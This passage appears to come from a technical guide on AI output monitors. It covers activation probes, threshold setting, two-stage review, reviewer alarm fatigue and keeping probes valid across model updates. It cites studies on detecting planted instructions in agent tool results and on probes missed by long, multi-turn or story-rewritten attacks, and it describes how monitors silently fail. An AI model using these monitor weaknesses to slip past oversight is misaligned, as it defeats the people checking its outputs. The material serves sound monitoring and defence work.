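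Coarse scores can also leave a detector with no usable threshold. *PrefixGuard* (2026) describes monitors that predict failures while an agent is still working. With a 10% limit on false alarms, 25 of 48 versions of the monitor raised no alert on any test task. The monitors sorted tasks into a few risk levels, and the highest level contained so many successful tasks that alerting on it would have exceeded the limit. On one benchmark, however, a version of the monitor caught 83.7% of failures with 8.8% false alarms. A builder should check that a detector's highest scores are distinct before relying on any threshold.

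### Gao's audit of four settings

Gao tested whether activation monitors with good AUROCs would make good alarms. He fixed each monitor and its thresholds before measuring the results, and set the thresholds for 5% and 10% limits with 95% confidence. The four settings were:

- **High-stakes inputs:** the monitor predicts whether an input describes a high-stakes situation.
- **Refusals:** the monitor predicts whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request, before it writes anything.
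- **Planted instructions:** an agent running on Qwen2.5-7B reads a tool result in which someone has hidden a malicious instruction, and the monitor predicts whether the agent will carry it out. One unit is a set of ten attempts at the same case.
- **Browser tasks:** the monitor reads Qwen2.5-7B's activations before each action in a customer-management program and predicts whether the task will fail. One unit is a task template.

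| Setting | Monitor | AUROC | Detected at the 5% setting | Detected at the 10% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs | Activations and text | 0.957 | 64.2% | 74.2% |
| Refusals | Activations and text | 0.935 | 71.9% | 78.2% |
| Planted instructions | Activations averaged over the request | 0.922 | 0 of 38 | 4 of 38 |
| Browser tasks | Activations at the last token | 0.874 | No threshold | No threshold |

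Gao had required at least 80% detection at both settings, and no monitor achieved it. That figure was his own choice, and a soft flag that catches 64% of faults may be well worth having. The high-stakes monitor also raised far fewer false alarms than its limit allowed, flagging 0.66% of normal inputs, or about 2 in 300. At that rate, the base-rate example would have 65 false flags instead of 495, and about half of all flags would be right. However, an estimate based on two false alarms is very uncertain.

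The result on planted instructions shows that a detector can have a high AUROC and still catch few or no unsafe attempts at a strict threshold. The AUROC of 0.922 averages over all pairs of safe and unsafe attempts, but a strict threshold depends only on the few highest-scoring safe attempts, which may outscore nearly every unsafe one. Grouping attempts also made detection harder, because Gao calculated the AUROC on single attempts but set the threshold using the highest score among the safe attempts in each set of ten.

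This monitor was a secondary one in Gao's plan. The two main activation monitors had AUROCs of about 0.80 and detected one or two of the 38 unsafe cases at the 5% setting. At the 10% setting they detected 20 and 22, but raised false alarms in 18.7% and 20.0% of the 75 cases that included a safe attempt, about twice the limit. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, a false alarm rate of 18.7% or more would have had a probability of about 0.2%. Both sets used the same model, code and type of attack but different user tasks, and that difference may have been enough to make the threshold unreliable. A monitor that used only text and metadata also had a false alarm rate of 20.0%, so the problem was not specific to activations.

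False alarms can also be concentrated in one application, which an overall rate does not show. At the 5% setting, the text-and-metadata monitor flagged 2.67% of the cases with a safe attempt. Both of these false alarms came from tasks in the workplace chat program Slack, where the rate was 14.29%, so reviewers responsible for Slack would have seen false alarms much more often than the overall rate suggests.

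For the browser tasks, Gao had 23 independent normal templates for calibration, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% limit, so he set no threshold. The test runs alone produced 2,237 rows of data, but recording more steps would not have helped because rows from the same template are not independent. A monitor without a threshold raises no false alarms, and Gao rightly does not count this as a success.

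Choosing the monitor with the highest AUROC can make the alarms worse. When Gao trained a refusal monitor specifically for false-positive rates up to 10%, its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the 10% setting rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, with fewer false alarms. The two measures can therefore move in opposite directions. This isn't a reliable training method, though, because Gao tried it after seeing the test results, and a similar attempt at the 5% setting reduced detection from 71.9% to 57.4%.

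### What activations add to text and metadata

Gao compared each activation monitor with one that used only what an outside observer could see at the same moment. For high-stakes inputs, this baseline used the words of the input. For refusals, it also had three forecasts from a larger model, Qwen-14B. For planted instructions, it had the visible history, metadata about the tools and the type of task, and three forecasts from Qwen-14B. The table shows detection at the 5% setting:

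| Setting | Text and metadata | Activations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs | 37.8% | 50.0% | 64.2% |
| Refusals | 61.3% | 71.9% | 71.9% |
| Planted instructions | 2 of 38 | 2 of 38 | 1 of 38 |

The evidence for activations is strongest on refusals, where they raised detection by 10.6 percentage points (95% interval 7.5 to 13.9) and produced fewer false alarms. Some of the test requests had appeared in the training data, but the combined monitor was still 8.3 points better on the 762 that had not. On high-stakes inputs, adding activations to the text gained 26.5 points, but the interval was wide (15.3 to 42.7) and the baseline was weak because it had no forecasts from a larger model. At the 10% setting, this gain shrank to 7.6 points and could have been zero.

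Using activations gave no measurable benefit on planted instructions. At the 10% setting, the combined monitor and the baseline made the same decision on every unsafe case. This is encouraging for a builder who rents a model and can't see its activations, although both monitors did badly here.

It may seem odd that activations can help at all when the observer sees the whole input. A model with fixed weights calculates its activations A from its input O, so A = f(O). Anyone who has O and the weights can work out A, and any rule that uses A is also a rule that uses O. In the notation of information theory,

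I(Y; A | O) = 0,

which means that once O is known, A carries no further information about the outcome Y. A detector with unlimited ability would therefore gain nothing from the activations.

Real detectors have limited ability. The number 8,633 fully determines its prime factors, 89 and 97, but a list of them still helps someone who needs them quickly. Similarly, a small classifier that counts words can't reproduce a language model's processing, and the activations supply some of the results ready-made. If adding activations improves detection, that shows the baseline was limited, not that the model had private knowledge or a hidden intention. This argument holds only if the baseline has the model's full input. If it lacks the system prompt, the activations may contain information about Y that the visible text does not.

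Gao acknowledges several limits to his results. Both agent tests used one layer of one model with 7 billion parameters, and the test on planted instructions used a single type of attack. Both also fell short of the sample sizes he had set in advance, with 38 unsafe cases instead of 40 and 28 normal test templates instead of 29. The other two tests used benchmarks whose earlier results he already knew. The ten-attempt unit is a stress test for systems that retry, so its rates don't apply to an agent that tries once. He did not choose the four settings at random, so they don't show how often activation monitors fail in general. He also did not measure the cost of human review.

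### Two thresholds instead of one

With a single threshold, the system treats a score just above it the same as the highest score. With two thresholds, the system passes outputs that score below the lower one, immediately flags those that score above the higher one, and sends the rest to a slower, more expensive reviewer, such as a larger model or a person.

Suppose the scores in the base-rate example fall into three groups:

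| Score | Outputs | Faulty | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9,000 | 10 | The system passes them |
| Middle | 900 | 50 | A larger model checks them |
| High | 100 | 40 | The system flags them |

If the larger model catches 90% of the faulty outputs it checks and wrongly flags 2% of the normal ones, it adds 45 correct flags and 17 false ones. The system then raises 162 flags in total, of which 85 (52%) are correct, and the larger model has checked only 9% of the outputs. It never receives the ten faulty outputs in the low group, so the lower threshold limits how many faults the system can catch, however good the larger model is.

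When a detector can leave cases undecided, its error rate depends on whether those cases are counted. In this example, the first detector decided 50 of the 100 faulty outputs and wrongly passed 10 of those 50. Its miss rate is 20% among decided cases but 10% among all faulty outputs. The 10% figure can mislead, because a detector that left nearly everything undecided could score very well on it. Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, therefore measure errors only among decided cases, separately for each true class.

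Their method searches for the pair of thresholds that leaves the fewest cases undecided while keeping both error rates under chosen limits, with a chosen level of confidence. They illustrate it on data about reoffending, with a 25% limit. A standard method that had to decide every case kept one error rate below 25%, but the other was well above it. When cases could be left undecided, both rates were typically below 25%. The guarantee still holds if the base rate changes, which is useful when nobody knows how common faults will be, but not if what faulty or normal cases look like changes. The method also needs labelled examples of both, so it doesn't suit a builder who has only a trusted set.

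### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained on the activations of a large commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google has since used the findings to deploy such probes. The paper's probes detect users' requests for help with cyberattacks, not inconsistencies in the model's answers. Their detection rates therefore don't apply to the flags discussed here, though the problems with thresholds and input length probably do.

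The probes learned from short prompts, and many of them failed on very long ones. For the long test, the researchers placed a harmful request before, after or among files of ordinary code, in prompts close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. The table shows the share of attacks each classifier missed and the share of harmless long prompts it flagged:

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
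|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| MultiMax probe with 20 heads, highest token | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a detection prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

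These results show the trade-off between mean and maximum pooling described earlier, here on extremely long inputs. Averaging the token scores missed most of the short harmful passages, while using the highest token score set off many false alarms.

The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected takes a weighted average of token scores in every ten-token window, then uses the highest average. With equal weights, a window with one stray token that scores 10 and nine that score −1 averages only 0.1, while a window filled by a harmful phrase whose tokens each score 10 averages 10. This change in pooling fixed most of the long-prompt failure without any long prompts in training. Training an ordinary attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but took 22 times as much compute.

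Training and use differed in more than length. The selected probe still missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of a conversation and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories to get past it.

Kramár and colleagues chose each threshold by weighing the errors instead of setting a limit on false alarms. They gave false alarms on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, missed attacks a weight of 5, and false alarms on harmless questions about security a weight of 2, then picked the threshold with the lowest weighted average error on validation data. In an earlier version that gave missed attacks a weight of 1, the same type of probe missed 16.7% of short attacks instead of 8.6%, but raised false alarms on 0.2% of ordinary short prompts instead of 0.7%. Which threshold is better depends on how much harm a miss does compared with a false alarm.

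On its own, the selected probe had a weighted error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash with a detection prompt, but it cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. (The paper's text claims that a related probe outperformed all the language models, but its results give that probe an error of 2.50%.) The researchers then combined the selected probe with Flash, using two thresholds to send Flash only the prompts on which the probe was uncertain. The combination had a lower error than Flash alone, used Flash on under 10% of prompts and cost roughly one-fiftieth as much.

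These figures are approximate. The paper gives the share of prompts sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. A cost of one-fiftieth would correspond to about 2% of prompts of average length, so the figures may describe different pairs of thresholds. The error bars are wide and overlap for most of the combinations, so the results don't establish which is best. They still support the general approach, because a builder could send several times as many prompts to the larger model and spend far less than if it checked every prompt.

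The success of a two-stage review depends partly on the second reviewer, a larger model, being right where the first is unsure. Those cases are likely to be harder than average, so a builder should measure the larger model's error rates on them specifically before adopting the arrangement.

Schirmer and colleagues found a similar trade-off between compute and quality when monitoring Mistral-7B's answers to math problems. At a false alarm rate of about 30%, a separate model that scored each step caught over 90% of wrong answers, while Mistral-7B's own token probabilities caught about 50%. Token probabilities may still work as a first stage that takes little compute, but a strict lower threshold on them would let many wrong answers through without review.

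### The people who review the flags

A flag is useful only if someone acts on it. If reviewers skip half of the flags in the base-rate example, the whole system catches 32% of faults instead of 64%, and the detector's test results would not show this drop.

Hospitals have long had this problem. According to *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework*, devices in adult intensive care produce about 820 alarms per patient per day, and earlier studies found that over 80% of alarms needed no action. The base-rate example is no better, with 89% of its flags false. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* links such alarms to alarm fatigue, in which staff become desensitised and respond late, inadequately or not at all. In one study covered by the review *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, 93% of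 nurses reported that fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms.

The share of useless alarms seems to matter as well as their number. In *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units*, nurses' average fatigue score was 27.6 where less than 30% of alarms needed no action and 35.4 where more than 70% needed none. The study surveyed nurses only once, so tired nurses may also have judged more alarms to be useless. Figures from different studies are hard to compare because researchers don't agree on a definition of alarm fatigue, as the review *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* points out.

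A soft flag sits in a queue without making a noise, so reviewers of model outputs may cope better with false alarms than nurses do. But like nurses, reviewers who have opened 20 flags and found nothing have good reason to look less carefully at the next one. At 11% precision, the probability of 20 false flags in a row is about 9%.

The threshold should depend partly on how many cases reviewers can examine properly. If a team has time for 100 cases but the threshold produces 559 flags, reviewers will choose which to read by chance or habit. The team would do better to raise the threshold or let reviewers work down from the highest score. Each flag should also show the evidence behind it, such as the claim and the missing log entry, because a reviewer can check that faster than a score alone. The builder should record how long each review takes and what the reviewer decides, since a sudden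 fall in review time may be an early sign that people have stopped examining the cases.

### Sampling what the detector did not flag

Reviewing flagged cases shows how many flags are right, but not how many faults the detector missed. In the base-rate example, the reviewers would find 64 faulty outputs but would not learn about the other 36. They would see the same flags if the detector had missed 1,000. To estimate the true-positive rate, reviewers also have to examine a random sample of unflagged outputs.

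Suppose reviewers check 500 of the 9,441 unflagged outputs and find two faults. That rate of 0.4% suggests about 38 missed faults in total and a true-positive rate of 64/(64 + 38), or 63%. The estimate is close to the truth here, but it is imprecise because it is based on only two faults. The 95% interval runs from about 5 to 136 missed faults, so the true-positive rate could be between 32% and 93%.

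Finding no faults in a small sample of unflagged outputs also doesn't show that few faults were missed. The formula for the calibration sample applies here too, with α as the share of unflagged outputs that are faulty. If 59 random unflagged outputs are all sound, the builder can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the remaining 9,441 are faulty. That still allows up to 472 missed faults, far more than the 100 faults in the whole example. Ruling out a rate above 0.5%, or about 47 missed faults, with the same confidence takes a sample of 598 outputs with no faults.

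When faults are rare, a builder can use reviewers' time better by sampling some groups of outputs more heavily. For instance, reviewers might check one in five outputs that scored just below the threshold and one in fifty of the other unflagged outputs. To estimate the number of missed faults, the builder then counts each fault found in the first group as five and each in the second as fifty. This estimate is more precise if most missed faults scored near the threshold. Faults that look completely normal to the detector remain hard to count, because a single one in the sample changes the estimate by fifty. The builder should still check some of the lowest-scoring outputs, because otherwise the estimate would leave out the faults that the detector is worst at finding.

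Reviewers should see flagged and unflagged cases mixed together, without the scores. If they know the detector passed an output, they may check it less thoroughly and repeat the detector's mistake. They also need a method that can reveal the fault, such as rerunning the tests or opening the cited source. If they only read the answer, a false but fluent one will pass a second time, and the estimated number of misses will be too low.

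## Keeping flags valid when the model or its serving changes

If the model changes but the detector does not, normal cases can score higher or lower than before, so the alarm threshold flags a different share of them. The evidence below comes from open models with at most 14 billion parameters, apart from one family with 32 billion, and most of the probes detect harmful requests rather than inconsistencies. The effects may be larger or smaller for other flags and for the strongest systems.

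### Why a frozen detector drifts

A detector is frozen if the builder keeps its weights and threshold while the model changes. Suppose normal cases have scores on a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and faulty cases have scores on the same curve with mean 3. A threshold of 2.326 flags 1% of normal cases. The table shows what happens if an update moves the scores and the threshold stays at 2.326:

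| Effect of the update | Normal cases flagged | Faulty cases caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 75% | 0.983 |
| Every score rises by 0.5 | 3.4% | 88% | 0.983 |
| Every score falls by 0.5 | 0.2% | 57% | 0.983 |
| Only the faulty scores fall, by 1 | 1.0% | 37% | 0.921 |

Adding the same amount to every score leaves their order unchanged, so the AUROC doesn't change either. But in a service with 10,000 normal outputs, the rise of 0.5 would increase false flags from about 100 to about 340. A fall of 0.5 would make the detector miss 43% of the faults instead of 25%, and this is harder to notice because reviewers only see fewer flags.

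The same shift has a larger relative effect on a stricter threshold. A rise of 0.5 multiplies a false-positive rate of 5% by about 2.5, a rate of 1% by 3.4 and a rate of 0.1% by 4.8.

### False-positive rates after public model updates

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured this drift on 16 public updates of models with up to 9 billion parameters. For each update, they trained a linear probe on the old model to detect harmful prompts and set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones. They then applied the same probe and threshold to the new model. They used a second dataset as well for two of the updates, giving 18 test cells.

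They counted a cell as damaged if the false-positive rate at least doubled or fell by at least half:

| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | Seven, mostly from a base model (a plain text predictor) to its assistant version | Nine, either new assistant versions or single steps of assistant training |
| Input to the assistant models | Raw text | Each model's own chat format |
| Rate at least doubled | 8 of 9 cells | 2 of 9 cells |
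| Rate fell by at least half | 0 of 9 cells | 1 of 9 cells |

The false-positive rate rose most, from 1.01% to 15.12%, when Mistral-7B v0.1 went from base model to assistant. The AUROC fell by only 0.0058, and no other cell's AUROC changed by more. The probe caught 79% of harmful prompts instead of 40%, but reviewers would have had about 15 times as many false alarms.

The probe's detection rate fell in only one cell, an update from Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2, where it dropped from 73.8% to 36.5%. The AUROC barely changed, from 0.9776 to 0.9733, so someone who checked only the AUROC would have concluded that the probe still worked.

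Shire and Kim warn against concluding from the table that updates to a finished assistant are safer than turning a base model into one, because the phases also differed in input format, data and the tokens the probe averaged over. They also chose the second set of updates, but not the first, by a rule fixed in advance. When they read only the last token of the input in the second phase, three cells changed category, and two of them had a much lower false-positive rate. That version also used newly selected layers, so the token position may not be the only reason for the changes.

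The amount of training also predicts the damage poorly. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B v0.1 on a safety dataset for only 25 steps, and at the worst-affected layer the false-positive rate reached 21 times its target. The same number of steps on general instructions gave 1.6 times the target. Longer training did not make the damage worse. Each result comes from a single training run, but together they are a good reason to re-test a detector after even a short fine-tune.

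*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) also shows that a stable AUROC can hide extra false alarms. Tsatsos moved probes from four base models to distilled versions, which their developers had trained on reasoning text from a stronger model. AUROC on the main test set changed by at most 0.011, but the share of harmless, dangerous-sounding prompts flagged at the default threshold went from 29–42% to 38–68%. The probes transfer in that they still rank prompts about as well, but a builder who kept the threshold would send many more harmless prompts to review.

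### Checks that reveal a shifted threshold

Shire and Kim compared several ways to detect the damage after an update. One raised an alarm if the AUROC had fallen by at least 0.05 or was below 0.70. The others used only stored benign prompts, scored with both the old and the new model.

Their main check estimates how much the false-positive rate has changed from the mean and standard deviation of those scores:

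R = P(Z > (T − μ₁)/σ₁) / P(Z > (T − μ₀)/σ₀)

Here Z is a standard normal variable, T is the threshold, μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ are those after it. The check raises an alarm if R is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the worked example, the rise of 0.5 gives R = 3.4.

They tried the checks on 156 layer cells, each of which is one of the first-phase cells tested at one layer of the model:

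| Check | Damaged layer cells flagged | Undamaged layer cells cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC rule | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated rate from stored benign prompts | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count of stored benign prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| General test for any change in the score distribution | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The direct count is a sensible default because it is simpler than the estimate and did about as well. The general test raised an alarm for nearly half of the undamaged layer cells because it responds to changes that don't affect the threshold. The 156 layer cells come from only seven updates, so the percentages are less certain than they would be with 156 independent cells.

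The worked example moves every score by the same amount, but real updates also change the spread of the scores. In the second phase, a model that allowed only a shift predicted the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 73% of layer cells. Also allowing the standard deviation to change raised this to 90.5%, but the figure was only 77% among layer cells where the rate had moved. A builder who adjusts a threshold only by the change in the average score would therefore often set it wrong.

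Measuring the similarity between old and new activations can't reliably replace these checks. When the model changed from Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, a standard similarity measure stayed above 0.99 (1 means identical up to rotation and scale), but the false-positive rate roughly tripled.

### Updates that damage the ranking

Some updates lower the AUROC. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) froze probes on two open models and tested them after the models were quantized, fine-tuned with LoRA, or both. Quantization stores numbers in fewer bits to save memory, and LoRA trains a small set of added weights. The AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 0.8% to 3.3% of tests after quantization alone, in 43% after LoRA, and in 54% after LoRA on a quantized model. Probes for private information had the most large drops, in 57% of tests, compared with 8% for probes that predict refusals.

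*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) reports a similar split. Standard probes on Qwen2.5-3B lost roughly 0.08 to 0.10 AUROC after small fine-tunes that taught the model to refuse, while quantization alone caused no comparable drop. Probes that described each input by its similarity to a set of anchor examples lost less than 0.05 on average.

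These losses are much larger than those Shire and Kim saw. Their LoRA runs lowered the AUROC by a median of about 0.009, compared with 0.037 in Duan's. The studies used different models, data, tasks and amounts of training, and Shire and Kim could not explain the difference. A builder should therefore measure both the AUROC and the rates at the threshold.

Quantization may also be less safe than Duan's AUROC figures suggest, since it could shift every score without changing the ranking, which is all AUROC measures. Shire and Kim cite a study of pruning (another compression method, which removes some of the weights) in which a frozen probe flagged fewer prompts at a fixed threshold.

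When the ranking has suffered, the activations often still contain the information the probe needs. Duan retrained probes on the updated models and recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Duan also repaired probes without labels by running the same prompts through the old and new models, fitting a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applying the frozen probe to the mapped activations. This repaired all 111 damaged probes in the test, counting a probe as repaired if it recovered half the lost AUROC or got back above 0.70. But a builder who realigns a probe this way still has to check its threshold. In Shire and Kim's tests, one version of such a map left the false-positive rate more than a factor of 1.5 from its target in every case, and another did so in about half of them.

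### Re-setting the threshold

If the scores have shifted but the ranking is intact, the builder can score stored benign cases with the new model and choose a new threshold from those scores. In the worked example, raising the threshold from 2.326 to 2.826 brings the false-positive rate back to 1% and the detection rate back to 75%. Shire and Kim did this with 1,000 stored benign prompts, and the average false-positive rate in the nine first-phase cells returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target.

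Re-setting the threshold does not guarantee the old detection rate. For the Mistral update with the largest rise, the re-set probe caught 35% of harmful prompts, compared with 40% before the update. Varshney (2026) simulated the two kinds of damage separately in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*. Re-setting the threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift of all scores, but only 17% to 37% of the accuracy lost when the signal itself became weaker. A weaker signal moves the faulty scores closer to the normal ones, so in the last row of the worked example, no threshold that flags 1% of normal cases can catch more than 37% of the faults.

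A single re-set is also less precise than Shire and Kim's averages over many random splits of the data. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives a rule for the number of benign cases:

n ≈ 4 / (r²p),

where p is the target false-positive rate and r is the acceptable relative error, with about 95% confidence. At a target of 1%, the builder needs 1,600 cases to get within 50% of the target, 6,400 to get within 25% and 40,000 to get within 10%. With 1,000 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 1.6%.

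Berlin's method is useful when several teams apply their own thresholds to the same score. At each release, it converts the new raw scores to a fixed scale on which 0.3 always means a false-positive rate of 1% and 0.5 means 0.1%, so the teams don't have to change their thresholds. On credit card fraud data, the rates from 10% down to 0.1% were within 2.3% of their targets. That test used one detector on one split of the data, so it doesn't show how closely the rates would match their targets across real updates.

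#### Clean and representative benign cases

Faulty cases in the benign reference set push the threshold up. When ten of Shire and Kim's 1,000 reference prompts were high-scoring harmful ones, the probe caught less than 2% of harmful prompts after its threshold was reset. This was a worst case, because accidental labelling mistakes would rarely all be among the highest scores. The builder should still inspect the highest-scoring reference cases by hand and restrict who can edit the set.

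Unlabelled live traffic is a risky replacement for checked cases. Shire and Kim tried keeping the share of traffic above the threshold the same before and after an update. This worked while 1% of the traffic was harmful, but the detection rate fell to 21–32% when harmful traffic rose to 5%.

The benign cases also have to resemble those the detector will be used on. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in one test set, but the same threshold caught only 19% to 34% of those in another. After the update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, Shire and Kim's probe flagged 1.2 times as many ordinary benign prompts as before, and 2.2 times as many harmless prompts that sound dangerous. A reference set should include such borderline cases, and the builder should report the false-positive rate on them separately.

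Flags on a model's answers are harder to keep valid than flags on prompts. Shire and Kim needed no new labels after an update because a harmless prompt stays harmless, but a new model may answer wrongly where the old one was right. The builder can run the old answers through the new model to see whether the detector's scores have shifted, but has to generate and check new answers to find the false-positive rate in use.

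### Numerical differences between servers

A detector's output can change even when the model's weights stay the same. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of a long sum can affect the total. With three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 twice gives 1.00, because each step rounds down. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total then rounds to 1.01. On a graphics processor, the order can depend on the batch size, the number of requests the server handles together. Number formats with fewer bits round more coarsely.

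Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, trained 768 probes on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and tested them under other batch sizes and number formats. The probes classified film reviews by sentiment and text messages as spam or not. The table compares pairs of runs on the same inputs:

| Where the probe reads | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Verdicts that changed | Where the generated text matched | Where it differed |
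|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | 0.04 | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| 5th generated token | 0.18 | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% |
| 20th generated token | 0.31 | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% |

Accuracy understates how many verdicts changed because gains and losses partly cancel. If 14 verdicts in 1,000 go from right to wrong and 14 go from wrong to right, 2.8% of the verdicts have changed but accuracy is the same. AUROC changed by at most 0.0005 in these comparisons, so the probes' rankings were stable.

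Most of the changed verdicts came from changes in the text. When two possible next tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can decide which one the model picks, and everything after it may differ. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, when only the batch size changed, the two runs had diverged by the 20th token in 25% of cases. In the more precise float32 format, the same change affected neither the text nor any of the 201,960 verdicts.

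A reviewer who reruns a flagged request may therefore get a different answer and a different verdict even if the detector is working correctly. It is better to save the original text and run the detector on that. Khatri also suggests software that gives the same result for every batch size. These tests used easy tasks and batches of only 4 to 16 requests, so a strict threshold may be less stable on a busy server.

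The float16 number format failed completely because some of Gemma-3-4B's activations were too large for it to represent, and the affected values became "not a number". Under the usual rules of computer arithmetic, such a value is never above a threshold, so a detector could pass every output without an error message. The builder should treat an invalid score as a detector fault and send the case to review.

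### A maintenance routine

The routine needs three sets of stored cases: normal cases from the current mix of tasks, including borderline ones that have caused false alarms; confirmed faults, grouped by type; and a small mixed set to rerun often. The builder should use Berlin's rule to make the normal set large enough for the precision they want. Shire and Kim kept 47 to 99 labelled cases per category of harmful prompt, enough to notice a large drop in detection but not a small one.

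| Change | Stored cases to rerun | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| New model version, or any fine-tuning | Normal cases and confirmed faults | False-positive and true-positive rates at the current threshold, and AUROC |
| Quantization or pruning | Normal cases and confirmed faults | The same |
| New system prompt or chat format | Normal cases and confirmed faults, in the new format | The same |
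| New batch size, number format or hardware | Small mixed set, several times | Share of verdicts that change, and invalid scores |
| New users or tasks | Normal cases, with newly checked ones from the new traffic | False-positive rate for each group |
| No known change | Small mixed set, on a schedule | Scores compared with the previous run |

The scheduled run matters most to a builder who rents a model, because the supplier may update it without notice. After a change to the model or its input format, the builder can work through these steps:

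1. Save the old scores, verdicts and threshold with the version records before the change.
2. Run the stored cases through the new system exactly as users will reach it. For flags on answers, check the new answers before counting any of them as normal.
3. Count the normal cases above the old threshold. With 1,000 cases and a 1% target, about 10 should exceed it. A count of 13 could be chance, but 34 means that the threshold has drifted.
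4. Compare the AUROC and the detection rate for each type of fault with their old values. If the ranking has become worse, realign or retrain the detector first.
5. Re-set the threshold on one part of the normal cases and measure the false-positive rate on the rest. If the detection rate at the new threshold is too low, replace the detector or accept more false alarms.
6. Once the new version is in use, review a random sample of flagged and unflagged outputs, and add the checked cases to the stored sets.

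This routine finds accidental drift, but models or inputs optimised against a detector can defeat it.
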